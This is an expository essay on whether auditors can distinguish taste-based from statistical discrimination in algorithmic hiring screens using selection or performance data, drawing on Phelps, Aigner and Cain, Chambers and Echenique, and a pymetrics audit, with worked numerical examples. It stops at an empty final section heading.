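# Can auditors tell statistical from taste-based discrimination in hiring algorithms using outcome data alone?

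## What is the auditor trying to tell apart, and from what data?

Many employers now use software to screen job applicants, deciding which ones to consider further. Suppose a screen passes 13% of applicants from group A and 6% from group B, and an auditor is asked why. If B applicants had less of the skill the job requires, that might fully explain the gap. If the two groups are equally skilled, economists have two standard explanations. The screen may apply a higher standard to group B, which they call taste-based discrimination, or it may apply the same standard to both groups but measure B applicants' skill less well, which is a form of statistical discrimination. The employer would have to remove a penalty in the first case and find a better test in the second. The auditor often has only records of who passed and, sometimes, of how the people hired went on to perform, so the question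 is how far those records can distinguish the two explanations.

### Taste, information and mistaken beliefs

Gary Becker developed the idea of taste-based discrimination in his doctoral dissertation and a 1957 book. Economists then usually assumed that employers care only about how productive their workers are. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that his theory added "discrimination coefficients", which let race, sex and other personal characteristics influence the choices of employers, workers and customers. Charles and Guryan (2011), in *Studying Discrimination*, describe the coefficient as a psychic price. A prejudiced employer who pays a worker from group B the wage w_B behaves as if the cost were w_B + d, where d measures the prejudice. The employer prefers that worker to an equally productive worker from group A only if w_B + d is below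 the group A worker's wage.

A B worker seems to cost $22 an hour to an employer who pays everyone $20 and has a d of $2. Because the wage is fixed, the extra $2 becomes a higher hiring bar: a B applicant has to promise $2 an hour more in output than an A applicant to look like an equally good bargain. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, likewise describe taste-based discrimination as setting different hiring thresholds for different groups. The employer need not personally dislike anyone, since marking down B applicants to please customers raises the bar in the same way as marking them down out of hostility. Becker thought workers and customers were far more important sources of discrimination in the market than employers.

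*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) describes employers who have no such distaste. It compares them to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule to dine outside the hotel without first looking into the alternatives. The traveller has nothing against hotels, but finding out about restaurants takes effort, and the rule is sensible if the hotel's is the worse choice at least half the time. In the same way, an employer who cannot easily discover how good each applicant is may use race or sex as a stand-in for the missing information.

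The traveller believes that the hotel is probably worse, but Phelps also considers an employer who believes that test scores measure one group's promise with more error. This case matters most to the auditor, because it can lead to unequal treatment of groups with identical skills. If a test is less reliable for group B, a sensible employer will attribute part of a high B score to luck and estimate the applicant's skill as closer to the average than the score suggests. When the hiring bar is well above average, fewer B applicants clear it. The 13% and 6% can arise this way even if the employer applies the same bar to everybody.

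Phelps and the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed different sources of inequality, as Fang and Moro (2010) point out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*. Later writers often cite the two together, and Phelps himself credited Arrow with discovering the same theory independently. In Phelps's theory, the groups already differ in some way when they reach the employer. In Arrow's, the employer's expectations create the difference. Employers expect few B workers to have acquired a skill, so they give less credit to signs that a particular B worker has it. B workers then gain less from acquiring the skill, so fewer do, and the employers' expectations prove correct. Coate and Loury (1993) show in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* that this can happen even when the groups start out identical. Onuchic (2023) explains in *Recent Contributions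 to Theories of Discrimination* that the inequality in such a model would vanish if employers and B workers could move together to the better set of expectations.

In Arrow's version, however, the groups already differ in skill when they apply for jobs. To detect this kind of discrimination, an auditor would have to find out how the difference arose, and hiring records do not go back that far. If two groups are equally skilled when they apply, only Phelps's version is relevant.

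Mistaken-belief discrimination, which Bohren and colleagues call inaccurate statistical discrimination, is unequal treatment caused by wrong beliefs about a group's skill or about how well a test measures that skill. An employer who wrongly believes B applicants are less skilled will reject more of them, even with no dislike of them and no real difference between the groups.

### The four steps of a hiring screen

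What an auditor can learn depends on which parts of the hiring screen they can see. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full view of one commercial system. It draws on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022.

An employer or its software screens applicants using information such as a résumé, a test score or an interview. Economists call this information a signal. For pymetrics, the signal is data on how an applicant plays 12 or 16 online games, which the company designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism.

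A model then turns the inputs into a score. In economic theory, the score is usually the best estimate of the applicant's skill that the signal allows. The pymetrics score instead measures how closely an applicant's gameplay resembles that of current employees in the role. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of these employees from that of random people in its database. A high score is a good guide to skill only if the employees are good at the job and their gameplay reflects it. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether gameplay predicts performance.

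The pymetrics scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the cut-off for passing at 0.5, as the company does in its own publications. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Some clients preferred finer grades, such as five tiers, and clients always made the final decision. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because an average position drew 2,404 applications, too many to review by hand.

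The last step is the later performance of the people the employer hires, such as their sales, their supervisors' ratings or how long they stay. Interviewers screen the applicants who pass the software's cut-off, so a difference in performance between groups may partly reflect the interviewers' choices as well as the software's. Nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed.

When an employer buys its screen from a vendor, knowledge of the four steps is scattered, roughly as follows.

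| | Inputs | Score | Pass or reject | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the employer shares it |
| Employer | Mostly held by the vendor | Sometimes only as a tier or colour | Yes | Yes, for the people it hired |
| Outside auditor | If the vendor gives access | If the vendor gives access | Usually | Only if the employer shares it |
| Regulator relying on published audits | No | Group rates at most | Group rates at most | No |

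An employer that builds its own screen can see everything in the first two rows. Outsiders see much less. Bommasani and colleagues had the inputs, scores and recommendations, which is far more than most auditors get, but they had no data on what happened after the recommendation. Their data on race were also incomplete, because only 40.2% of applicants had reported it and each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask.

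The bottom row of the table describes New York City, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines such a tool by its "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, so the law applies midway through the hiring process. The detailed rules, in the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), list historical data, test data and historical data from other employers as possible material for an audit. An audit may therefore describe how a tool treated another firm's applicants. According to the National Law Review, the published results must include the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the selection or scoring rates. These figures show who passed or scored well, but not how anyone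 performed in the job.

### Selection data and performance data

Writers on discrimination use "outcome" for two things. Bommasani and colleagues use it for the recommendation made about an applicant. Bohren and colleagues call a test "outcomes-based" when it compares decisions with what happened afterwards, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans. An auditor with "outcome data" might therefore have selection data (records of who passed and who did not, with their scores where available) or performance data (records of how the people hired did in the job).

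The basic figure in selection data is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example, the selection rates before rounding are 13.2% and 5.7%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.43, well below the 0.8 threshold under which American guidelines treat a gap as a possible legal problem.

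The impact ratio depends heavily on which applications it covers. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had pooled applications in this way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately, as the guidelines require. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. The share was still 10.6% after a correction for the number of tests. An auditor with only the pooled rates could not have detected the wider gaps in these positions.

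### Whose result is the "identifiability distinction"?

Economists say that data identify a quantity when only one value of that quantity is consistent with the data. Phelps, after whom statistical discrimination is named, described in a three-page article how an employer would predict an applicant's qualifications from a test score and, where useful, from race or sex. He did not examine what an outsider could infer from the employer's decisions, so the article does not show when an outsider can identify this kind of discrimination. Phelps ended by saying that he did not know whether most discrimination was statistical, and that it would be no less damaging to its victims if it were.

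Nearly half a century later, Chambers and Echenique (2018) proved the result about identification in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*. In their model, employers observe signals about workers, assign them to tasks and pay them their expected output. A group's signal structure describes how often each signal occurs in the group and what it implies about skill. Chambers and Echenique prove that equally skilled groups can receive different average pay exactly when the distribution of skills does not uniquely determine the signal structure. The abstract of the journal version, *A Characterisation of 'Phelpsian' Statistical Discrimination* (2021), limits the claim to discrimination that depends on how informative the signals are and on how well employers can match workers to tasks.

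The theorem is about recovering signals. It cannot help an auditor identify employers' motives, because every employer in the model pays for expected output and none penalizes a group out of distaste. Chambers and Echenique mention Becker's theory of taste-based discrimination in a footnote but set it aside. They also start from the full distribution of skills in a population, whereas an auditor with performance data knows something about the skills of those hired and very little about anyone else's.

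Telling motives apart is a separate problem with its own literature, and Charles and Guryan are pessimistic about much of it. Prejudice and poor information often lead to the same results in the labour market. Charles and Guryan think most studies that claim to support one explanation have findings that some version of the other could also produce. One study they discuss found that self-employed Black workers earned less than comparable White ones, as a theory of customer prejudice predicts. But unprejudiced customers who expected lower quality from Black workers on average, and so offered them lower prices, could have produced the same pattern. Charles and Guryan see more promise in research that measures prejudice or information directly, which a list of who passed a screen does not do.

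## How can an unprejudiced employer treat equally skilled groups differently?

An employer who cares only about skill still has to estimate it. In the model that Phelps proposed, the employer sees a test score that measures each applicant's skill with some error:

y = θ + noise

Here y is the score and θ is the skill. Skill and noise both follow a bell curve, and the noise averages zero, so scores are too high as often as they are too low. The score stands for any kind of signal.

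Because luck affects scores, a sensible employer places the applicant's skill somewhere between the score and the average for the applicant's group. How close to the score depends on the test's reliability, γ, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill:

γ = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(noise))

The applicant's expected skill, R, is then a weighted average:

R = (1 − γ) × (group mean) + γ × y

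γ is 1 when the test is perfect, so the employer takes the score as it stands, and 0 when the test is useless, so the employer assigns everyone in the group the group's average. Aigner and Cain (1977) note in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that an employer could find the right weights by comparing past recruits' scores with their later performance.

Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of skill, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that someone with a skill of 1 is more skilled than about 84% of people. The test has a reliability of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An A applicant who scores 2 has an expected skill of 1.6, while a B applicant with the same score has an expected skill of 0.8.

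### Groups with different average skill

Phelps begins with a different case, in which the test is equally reliable for everyone but the employer believes that social disadvantage has left Black applicants less qualified on average. Only the group mean in the formula differs between the groups. If B's mean were −0.5 and the test had a reliability of 0.8 for both groups, a score of 1.5 would imply an expected skill of 1.2 for an A applicant and 1.1 for a B applicant. With a reliability of 0.4, the figures would be 0.6 and 0.3, because the employer gives the group mean more weight when the test is less reliable.

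Aigner and Cain do not regard this as economic discrimination, by which they mean pay out of proportion to productivity. If B workers really are less productive on average, an employer who paid equally for equal scores would overpay them relative to A workers. Aigner and Cain place the unfairness earlier, in schooling and training. But they accept that a B worker who is as skilled as an A worker will on average earn less, because the employer adjusts the estimate of each worker's skill towards their group's average. They call this inequality "profoundly disturbing".

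The employer may also be wrong about the averages, which would be mistaken-belief discrimination. Aigner and Cain doubt that such errors can last, because competitors with more accurate beliefs would take business from employers who misjudge workers. They add that a gap between believed and actual productivity has the same effect in the analysis as a distaste for the group. Underestimating B's mean lowers the expected skill of every B applicant by the same amount, so it acts like a fixed penalty on the group.

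### Equal skill, unequal tests

In his second case, Phelps assumed that skill varies more among Black applicants while the noise is the same for everyone, which makes their scores more credible. Above some score, the employer expects a Black applicant to outperform a White applicant with the same score. Later work, including surveys such as Fang and Moro's, usually presents unequal noise as his second case. Phelps mentions unequal noise only in a short paragraph near the end of his article, but Aigner and Cain found it the more plausible assumption.

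They also showed that unequal noise does not by itself create a gap in average pay. The B applicant's expected skill is 0.8 below the A applicant's at a score of 2, but 0.8 above it at a score of −2, where the employer attributes part of the low score to bad luck. If the employer pays each worker in proportion to expected skill, the losses of high-scoring B workers and the gains of low-scoring ones cancel out. The average score in a group equals its average skill, so the average of R is (1 − γ) × (group mean) + γ × (group mean), which equals the group mean for any γ.

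Onuchic explains that whenever pay rises in a straight line with expected skill, two equally skilled groups must earn the same on average, with or without bell curves, because a rational employer's estimates are right on average. Unequal reliability still affects who gains within each group. The employer's estimate averages 0.8 for a group B worker with a true skill of 2, compared with 1.6 for an equally skilled group A worker, so the most skilled members of group B lose most.

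The groups' averages can differ only if employers value applicants at something other than their expected skill, or if the groups' skills differ. Aigner and Cain's main proposal was that employers dislike risk. The score leaves some uncertainty about an applicant's skill, with a remaining variance of 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. A cautious employer values each applicant at R − k × (remaining variance), where R is the applicant's expected skill given the score and k measures the dislike of risk. If k is 1, every B applicant loses 0.4 more than every A applicant. This extra loss is a fixed deduction from B applicants' expected skill, just as a taste-based penalty would be, although the employer's only motive is caution.

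Aigner and Cain doubted their own proposal. Large firms can spread the risk of a few bad hires over many employees, and less cautious employers would bid up the wages of B workers. A large wage discount would also give someone a reason to develop a better test. They thought the pay gaps between Black and White workers with the same schooling, perhaps 10 to 30 percent, were too large for caution to explain.

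Unequal treatment can also arise through training, in a model that Fang and Moro take from work by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz. As in Arrow's theory, workers invest less in skills when employers give them less credit for those skills. In this model, investment is proportional to reliability. With reliabilities of 0.8 for A workers and 0.4 for B workers, B workers would invest half as much and be less skilled when they apply.

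### A pass/fail cut-off

With a hiring screen, the outcome doesn't rise in a straight line with expected skill, for a simpler reason. Everyone whose expected skill is above the cut-off passes and everyone else fails, however far below it they are. The employer's doubts about B applicants' scores still raise its estimates of low scorers' skill, but this doesn't help those who fail anyway. High-scoring B applicants still bear the full disadvantage of those doubts.

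Aigner and Cain took this idea from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike and illustrated it with an extreme case. A test measures skill perfectly for White applicants but not at all for Black applicants, and the employer accepts only those whose expected skill is just above average or higher. Half of the White applicants pass and no Black applicants do, because the employer expects every Black applicant to be average. Aigner and Cain thought the model suited college admissions better than the labour market, where wages can adjust. A hiring screen is closer to college admissions in this respect.

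The less extreme example works the same way. The variance of R is γ² times the variance of the scores, which equals γ when skill has a variance of 1. Expected skill therefore has a standard deviation of 0.89 in group A (the square root of 0.8) and 0.63 in group B (the square root of 0.4). The employer's estimates for B applicants are closer to the average, so fewer B applicants reach a high cut-off. A cut-off of 1 is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean for A and 1.58 for B. On a bell curve, 13.2% of A applicants and 5.7% of B applicants exceed it, as in the auditor's example.

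The employer requires the same expected skill of everyone, but an A applicant needs a test score of 1.25 to meet that standard and a B applicant needs 2.5. Someone who looked only at the required scores could easily conclude that the employer was prejudiced.

The result also depends on the employer knowing which test scores are unreliable and discounting them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) considers a decision-maker who does not know that one group's estimates are noisier. If the employer in the example took scores at face value and passed everyone above 1.25, 21.5% of B applicants would pass, compared with 13.2% of A applicants, because B's scores are noisier and more B applicants would score above the cutoff by luck.

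### The same pass rates from a penalty

Now suppose the test has a reliability of 0.8 for both groups, and the employer subtracts a penalty of 0.414 from the expected skill of every B applicant. A applicants still need an expected skill of 1, but B applicants need 1.414. Expected skill now has a standard deviation of 0.89 in both groups, so B's bar is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. As before, 13.2% of A applicants and 5.7% of B applicants pass.

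The match does not depend on well-chosen numbers. For any cut-off t above the mean of 0 and any pair of reliabilities with γ_A larger than γ_B, the penalty that produces the same pass rates is

τ = t × (√(γ_A / γ_B) − 1)

In the example, γ_A is twice γ_B, so the penalty is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. People hired under the two policies would differ in average skill but have the same pass rates.

A false belief could also produce the same figures. With a reliability of 0.8, the group mean has a weight of only 0.2 in the estimate, so the employer would have to believe that B's average skill was about 2.07 below its true value. That is a large error, roughly the distance between an average applicant and one in the bottom 2%. With less reliable tests, the group mean gets more weight, so a smaller error would be enough.

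### When most applicants pass

Unreliable measurement hurts B applicants only if the cut-off is above average. If the employer lowers the cut-off to −1, rejecting only those who look clearly unsuitable, 94.3% of B applicants pass, compared with 86.8% of A applicants. Few B applicants have an expected skill that low, because the employer discounts their low scores as well as their high ones.

| Cut-off | A passes | B passes, less reliable test | B passes, equally reliable test and a penalty of 0.414 |
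|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 86.8% | 94.3% | 74.4% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 13.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.35% |

The penalty lowers B's pass rate at every cut-off, whereas the less reliable test lowers it when the cut-off is above average and raises it when the cut-off is below average. At a cut-off of −1, for example, 94.3% of B applicants pass with the less reliable test. An employer whose tests were equally reliable for both groups would have to give B applicants a bonus of 0.414 to pass the same share.

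Morgan and Várdy (2006), in *Diversity in the Workplace*, find the same reversal in a model of an employer who interviews candidates one at a time. Half of all candidates can do the job, but interviews reveal less about minority candidates. An employer who must be 95% sure that a candidate can do the job will hire very few minority candidates, while one who needs to be only 5% sure will hire almost all of them, because a vague interview rarely moves an estimate far from 50%. Morgan and Várdy therefore expect minorities to be most underrepresented in jobs that demand rare skills and in jobs where firing is expensive enough to make employers cautious.

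Morgan and Várdy also predict that minority workers gain most in a boom, when employers have to be less selective. Unemployment among Muslim minorities in the Netherlands fell from over 30% in 1995 to around 9% in 2001, then rose to 24% by 2005. Among the nonimmigrant Dutch, it fell from about 6.5% to 3%, then rose to 5%. Morgan and Várdy call this roughly consistent with their model, but it is weak evidence against prejudice, because a prejudiced employer also loses more by turning away good workers when workers are scarce.

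Fang and Moro describe a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which many candidates compete for a few jobs. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the better-measured group takes every job approaches one. The last row of the table shows the start of this trend, with an impact ratio of about 0.06.

The pymetrics models recommended more than half of applicants on average, which suggests a bar below the middle of the pool. If their scores were expected skill in Phelps's sense and the groups were equally skilled, noisier measurement of Black applicants should have raised their pass rate, but that rate was lower than White applicants'. If a screen instead used noisy scores without adjusting them and passed everyone above −1.25, 86.8% of A applicants and 78.5% of B applicants would get through. An auditor who suspects unequal reliability therefore needs to know both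 where the bar is and whether the score already allows for noise.

### Do tests predict less well for some groups?

Estimates of skill may be less reliable for one group than another for several reasons. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) suggests that interviewers may be more confident about candidates from groups they know well. Morgan and Várdy point to differences in how people from different cultures present themselves. According to *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, estimates built from past selections can also be noisier for a minority because there are fewer past cases. But Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, observe that beyond a few such factors, models often don't specify where the difference comes from.

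Aigner and Cain relied on a 1973 review by Robert Linn, which found that the SAT predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for White students. A later meta-analysis covered more than a million people who had taken cognitive tests for jobs, education or the military. The average correlation between test scores and later performance was 0.33 in White and Asian samples, 0.30 in Hispanic samples and 0.24 in Black samples.

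Those figures would be enough to produce a gap like the one in the example. If performance is measured equally well in both groups, the standard deviations of expected skill are also in the ratio 0.33 to 0.24. An employer whose bar passed 13.2% of White applicants would then pass 6.2% of equally skilled Black applicants.

These correlations may be misleading, however, because researchers can usually compare scores with performance only for people who were selected. Selection removes low scorers, which narrows the range of scores and weakens the correlation. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014) showed in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings* that applying the same cut-off to everyone narrows the range more among Black test-takers than among White ones. In their simulations, this alone could account for the apparent difference in how well the tests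 predict performance. The meta-analysis lacked the data to correct for this within each group, so the true difference could be much smaller than the one between the reported correlations of 0.33 and 0.24, or absent.

At least one workplace study found the reverse. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* compared test scores with objective measures of output for 972 employees of a garment manufacturer, and found a stronger correlation for Black employees than for White ones. Results from a single firm cannot overturn a pattern across many samples, but they are a reason not to assume that a particular employer's test predicts performance less well for Black applicants.

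Using University of California data, Rothstein (2004) estimated in *College performance predictions and the SAT* that the SAT adds about 20% less to predictions of first-year grades than the usual methods imply. Much of the test's predictive power came from its correlation with the demographics of students' high schools. This suggests that a test can predict well across a whole population partly by reflecting where people went to school, though it is not evidence that the SAT is less reliable for one group.

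A test can also be wrong by a similar amount for most of a group, which is different from being unreliable. Mbekeani and Koretz report in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that Black and Hispanic students on average earn lower first-year grades than their admissions scores predict, perhaps partly because of the high schools they attended. Aigner and Cain consider a constant error like this harmless if the employer knows about it, because the employer can adjust the scores by that amount. An uncorrected error that lowers B's scores works like a penalty.

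*Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Borjas and Goldberg, 1978) gives a small example of a biased test. Two of four White applicants and two of four Black applicants are qualified. The test passes three White applicants and only one Black applicant, yet the correlation between passing and being qualified is 0.58 in both groups. An auditor who checked only whether the test predicted equally well for both groups would miss the bias.

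Less is known about résumé screening and interviews. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and qualifications to 9,220 job advertisements. In management jobs, callback rates for Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28 percent below those for White men. Gaps were smaller in routine jobs, where employers can rely more on information they can verify. In those jobs, a sales internship narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 percentage points, and having both programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. Neither narrowed the gap in jobs that depend more on subjective judgement.

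One would expect this pattern if employers read minority applicants' résumés less accurately, but Braun and colleagues assume that difference in accuracy rather than measure it. They also assume that employers do not fully discount the noisier impressions. An employer who discounted them as the employer in Phelps's model does would rely less on subjective impressions of minority applicants, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken or even reverse the predicted pattern.

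## Can an employer's signals be recovered from the distribution of skills?

An auditor who knows how skill is distributed in groups A and B, but has never seen the employer's test, cannot work out how reliable the test is for either group, because the same skills are compatible with any reliability from 0 to 1. Using a model that doesn't assume bell curves or a single test score, Chambers and Echenique prove that an auditor can recover the signals from the distribution of skills only when the employer's possible beliefs about applicants are very limited. In every other case, equally skilled groups can receive different average pay.

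### Two skill types, three beliefs

Suppose applicants are either skilled or unskilled, and a screen estimates each applicant's probability of being skilled. It assigns 0.2 to half of group A and 0.8 to the other half, but 0.5 to everyone in group B. If these probabilities are accurate, half of each group is skilled. Yet an employer who passes only applicants with a probability above 0.6 will pass half of group A and nobody from group B.

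An auditor who knew only that half of group B was skilled could not tell that all its members were at 0.5. Half of them might be at 0.2 and half at 0.8, as in group A, or a quarter might be at 0.2, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 0.8. The share of the group that would pass ranges from none to half, depending on the mixture.

If the screen could never assign 0.5, the auditor would not have this problem. A group that was half skilled would need half its members at 0.2 and half at 0.8, and a group that was 44% skilled would need exactly 40% at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2. The share of skilled applicants would then determine the signal structure, and equally skilled groups would have equal pass rates at any cut-off.

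### The general model

Chambers and Echenique allow any finite number of skill types. The types need not run from worse to better, since one worker may be good with customers and another with numbers. A task is a list of the revenues that workers of each type would produce in it, and a firm is a set of tasks. The firm sees a signal about a worker, estimates how likely the worker is to be of each type, and assigns the worker to the task with the highest expected revenue. Competition for workers forces it to pay out all of that revenue. A worker's pay is therefore

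v(s) = the maximum, over the firm's tasks a, of a(1)s(1) + a(2)s(2) + … + a(n)s(n)

where s(1) is the probability that the worker is of type 1, a(1) is the revenue a type 1 worker produces in task a, and so on for all n types.

Chambers and Echenique label each signal by the belief it produces. Two very different résumés count as the same signal if they lead the firm to the same belief, and the same test score counts as two different signals if it leads to different beliefs about an A applicant and a B applicant. Onuchic notes that this rules out unequal treatment of two people with the same signal. The groups' averages can still differ because some beliefs occur more often in one group than in the other.

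The firm's beliefs are also right on average. If it assigns members of a group an average chance of one in three of being type 1, then a third of the group is type 1.

A hiring screen fits the model if we treat hiring and rejecting an applicant as the firm's two tasks, with rejection bringing in zero revenue. Suppose hiring a skilled applicant brings in 0.4 and hiring an unskilled one loses 0.6. The expected revenue from hiring is then the applicant's probability of being skilled minus 0.6, so the firm hires everyone whose probability is above 0.6, as in the example.

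### Three equivalent properties

The theorem concerns the list of beliefs that a firm might hold about workers from any group. Chambers and Echenique define three properties that such a list may have:

- It is *non-discriminatory* if any two groups with the same distribution of skills would receive the same average pay, whatever tasks the firm had.
- It is *identified* if each distribution of skills could have come from only one signal structure.
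- It *admits fair valuations* if, for every firm, one can set a fixed price on each skill type so that every worker's pay equals the average of those prices, weighted by the firm's belief about that worker.

They prove that a list with any one of these properties has all three. They also prove that firms with two tasks are enough to reveal a list that lacks them, so even a simple choice between hiring and rejecting can produce a gap.

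An identified list cannot contain more beliefs than there are skill types. If applicants either can or cannot do the job, there are two skill types, and identification fails with three or more possible beliefs because any middle belief is a weighted average of the highest and lowest. Almost every real screen fails in this case, since even a five-point rating normally produces more than two beliefs. Distinguishing more skill types raises the limit, but this doesn't help when equally skilled groups take tests of different quality. The list has to cover the beliefs that arise in both groups, whose different signal structures correspond to the same distribution of skills. That distribution therefore cannot determine which structure a group has.

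### The three-skill example

Chambers and Echenique illustrate the theorem with three skill types, here called X, Y and Z, which are equally common in groups A and B. The firm has two tasks, say selling and coding. In selling, an X worker produces 1 and the others produce nothing. In coding, an X worker produces nothing, a Y worker produces 1/2 and a Z worker produces 3. The firm can hold four beliefs.

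| The firm's belief about a worker | Share of group A | Share of group B | Best task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly X | 1/3 | 0 | Selling | 1 |
| X or Y, equally likely | 0 | 2/3 | Selling | 1/2 |
| Y or Z, equally likely | 2/3 | 0 | Coding | 7/4 |
| Certainly Z | 0 | 1/3 | Coding | 3 |

Average pay is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 7/4 = 3/2 in group A, and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 3 = 4/3 in group B. The whole difference comes from what Y workers produce. The firm has them code in group A, where it cannot tell them from Z workers, and sell in group B, where it cannot tell them from X workers. Each Y worker produces 1/2 when coding and nothing when selling. Y workers are a third of each group, so the gap in average pay is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

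No set of fair prices is consistent with these wages. The firm pays known X workers 1 and known Z workers 3, so those would have to be their prices. Workers equally likely to be X or Y receive 1/2, the average of 1 and 0, so the price of a Y worker would have to be 0. But workers equally likely to be Y or Z receive 7/4, the average of 1/2 and 3, so the price of a Y worker would have to be 1/2.

Group B would also earn an average of 3/2 if its signals were like group A's, and perfect knowledge of every worker's skills would not raise that average. Chambers and Echenique connect this to Bayesian persuasion, the branch of economics that studies how best to design signals. None of the four beliefs in their example is a blurred version of the others, so they conclude that discrimination can arise when an employer has different information about two groups, even if it does not have better information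 about either.

### Why the properties go together

One direction of the proof is easy. If skills determine the signal structure, equally skilled groups have the same signals and must receive the same average pay. If valuations are fair, a group's average pay is the price of each skill type times the share of its workers who have it, summed over skill types, so equally skilled groups again receive the same average pay.

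For the other direction, Chambers and Echenique use the shape of the pay function. The expected revenue from any one task follows a straight line as the firm's belief about a worker changes. Pay is the highest of these lines at each belief, so its graph is convex, with straight segments and an upward bend wherever the firm switches tasks. If the firm's beliefs about a group's workers are split evenly between two points, that group can therefore earn more on average than a group whose workers are all believed to be at the midpoint, but never less.

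Suppose one possible belief is an average of others, as 0.5 is of 0.2 and 0.8. Chambers and Echenique construct a firm that switches tasks at that belief. In the two-skill case, one task could earn the firm 0.5 from a skilled worker and lose it 0.5 on an unskilled one, while the other did the reverse. A worker at 0.5 would earn the firm nothing on average in either task, but a worker at 0.2 or 0.8 would earn it 0.3 in one of them, so group A would average 0.3 and group B would get nothing. A non-discriminatory list therefore cannot contain a belief that is an average of others.

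The remaining beliefs are all corners of the shape they span. If that shape is a simplex (a line segment, a triangle or the equivalent in more dimensions), every point inside it is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way. The overall distribution of skills is one such point, so it determines how often each belief occurs. This fails for a four-sided figure, because the point where its diagonals cross is a mixture of either pair of opposite corners. The four beliefs in the table form such a figure. Group A's beliefs are at the ends of one diagonal and group B's at the ends of the other, and the diagonals cross at the groups' shared skill distribution of one third each. Chambers and Echenique use a known result about simplices to show that whenever the shape is not a simplex, some pair of tasks would pay two mixtures with the same skill distribution differently.

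### Is discrimination inevitable?

In *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) call their interpretation of this theorem dismal. If a list of beliefs is identified, groups with the same skills must have the same signals. Discrimination is then impossible only because no equally skilled groups differ in their signals. Whenever such groups differ, some firm would pay them differently. On this reading, which seems right, the theorem has less to do with an analyst's data than the word "identified" suggests.

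"Inevitable" is still a strong word for the result because, as Onuchic points out, the theorem counts discrimination as present if even one conceivable set of tasks would produce a gap. It does not imply that any particular employer treats equally skilled groups differently. For example, a firm that needed only salespeople and paid them their expected revenue would pay groups A and B the same average, 1/3.

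Escudé and colleagues also work out which group loses, using a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. This is also true exactly when the first source produces beliefs that are more spread out around the same average. For example, group A's 0.2 and 0.8 are more spread out than group B's 0.5.

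Escudé and colleagues replace Blackwell's decisions with firms and the value of a decision with workers' pay. If signals about group A are more informative in Blackwell's sense than signals about group B, no firm pays B more than A on average and some firms pay B less, which they call systematic discrimination. If the signals differ but neither group's are more informative, some firms pay A more and others pay B more, which they call unsystematic discrimination. One of the two occurs unless both groups have identical signal structures.

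The three-skill example is a case of unsystematic discrimination. A second firm might have the tasks reversed, so that selling earns 3 from an X worker and 1/2 from a Y worker, while coding earns 1 from a Z worker and nothing from the rest. Group B would then average 3/2 and group A 4/3. Chambers and Echenique cited such cases to argue that Phelps, and Aigner and Cain, were wrong to focus on how informative a test is. Escudé and colleagues partly defend the older view, because a group loses or breaks even at every firm only when the signals about it are less informative.

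### Average pay and pass rates

An auditor could easily misapply Blackwell's theorem, because it ranks groups by average pay, whereas selection data contain pass rates. In the two-skill example, an applicant who passes receives "pay" equal to the amount by which their probability of being skilled exceeds the cut-off, and an applicant who fails receives nothing.

| Cut-off | A passes | B passes | A's average pay | B's average pay |
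|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |

Group A has the higher average pay at both cut-offs, as Blackwell's theorem requires. But at a cut-off of 0.4, every B applicant passes and half of the A applicants fail. Morgan and Várdy found the same reversal when employers become less selective. The group with the lower pass rate may therefore be the one the screen measures better, so an auditor cannot tell from the direction of the gap alone which group has the less informative signals.

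### When interviews are expensive

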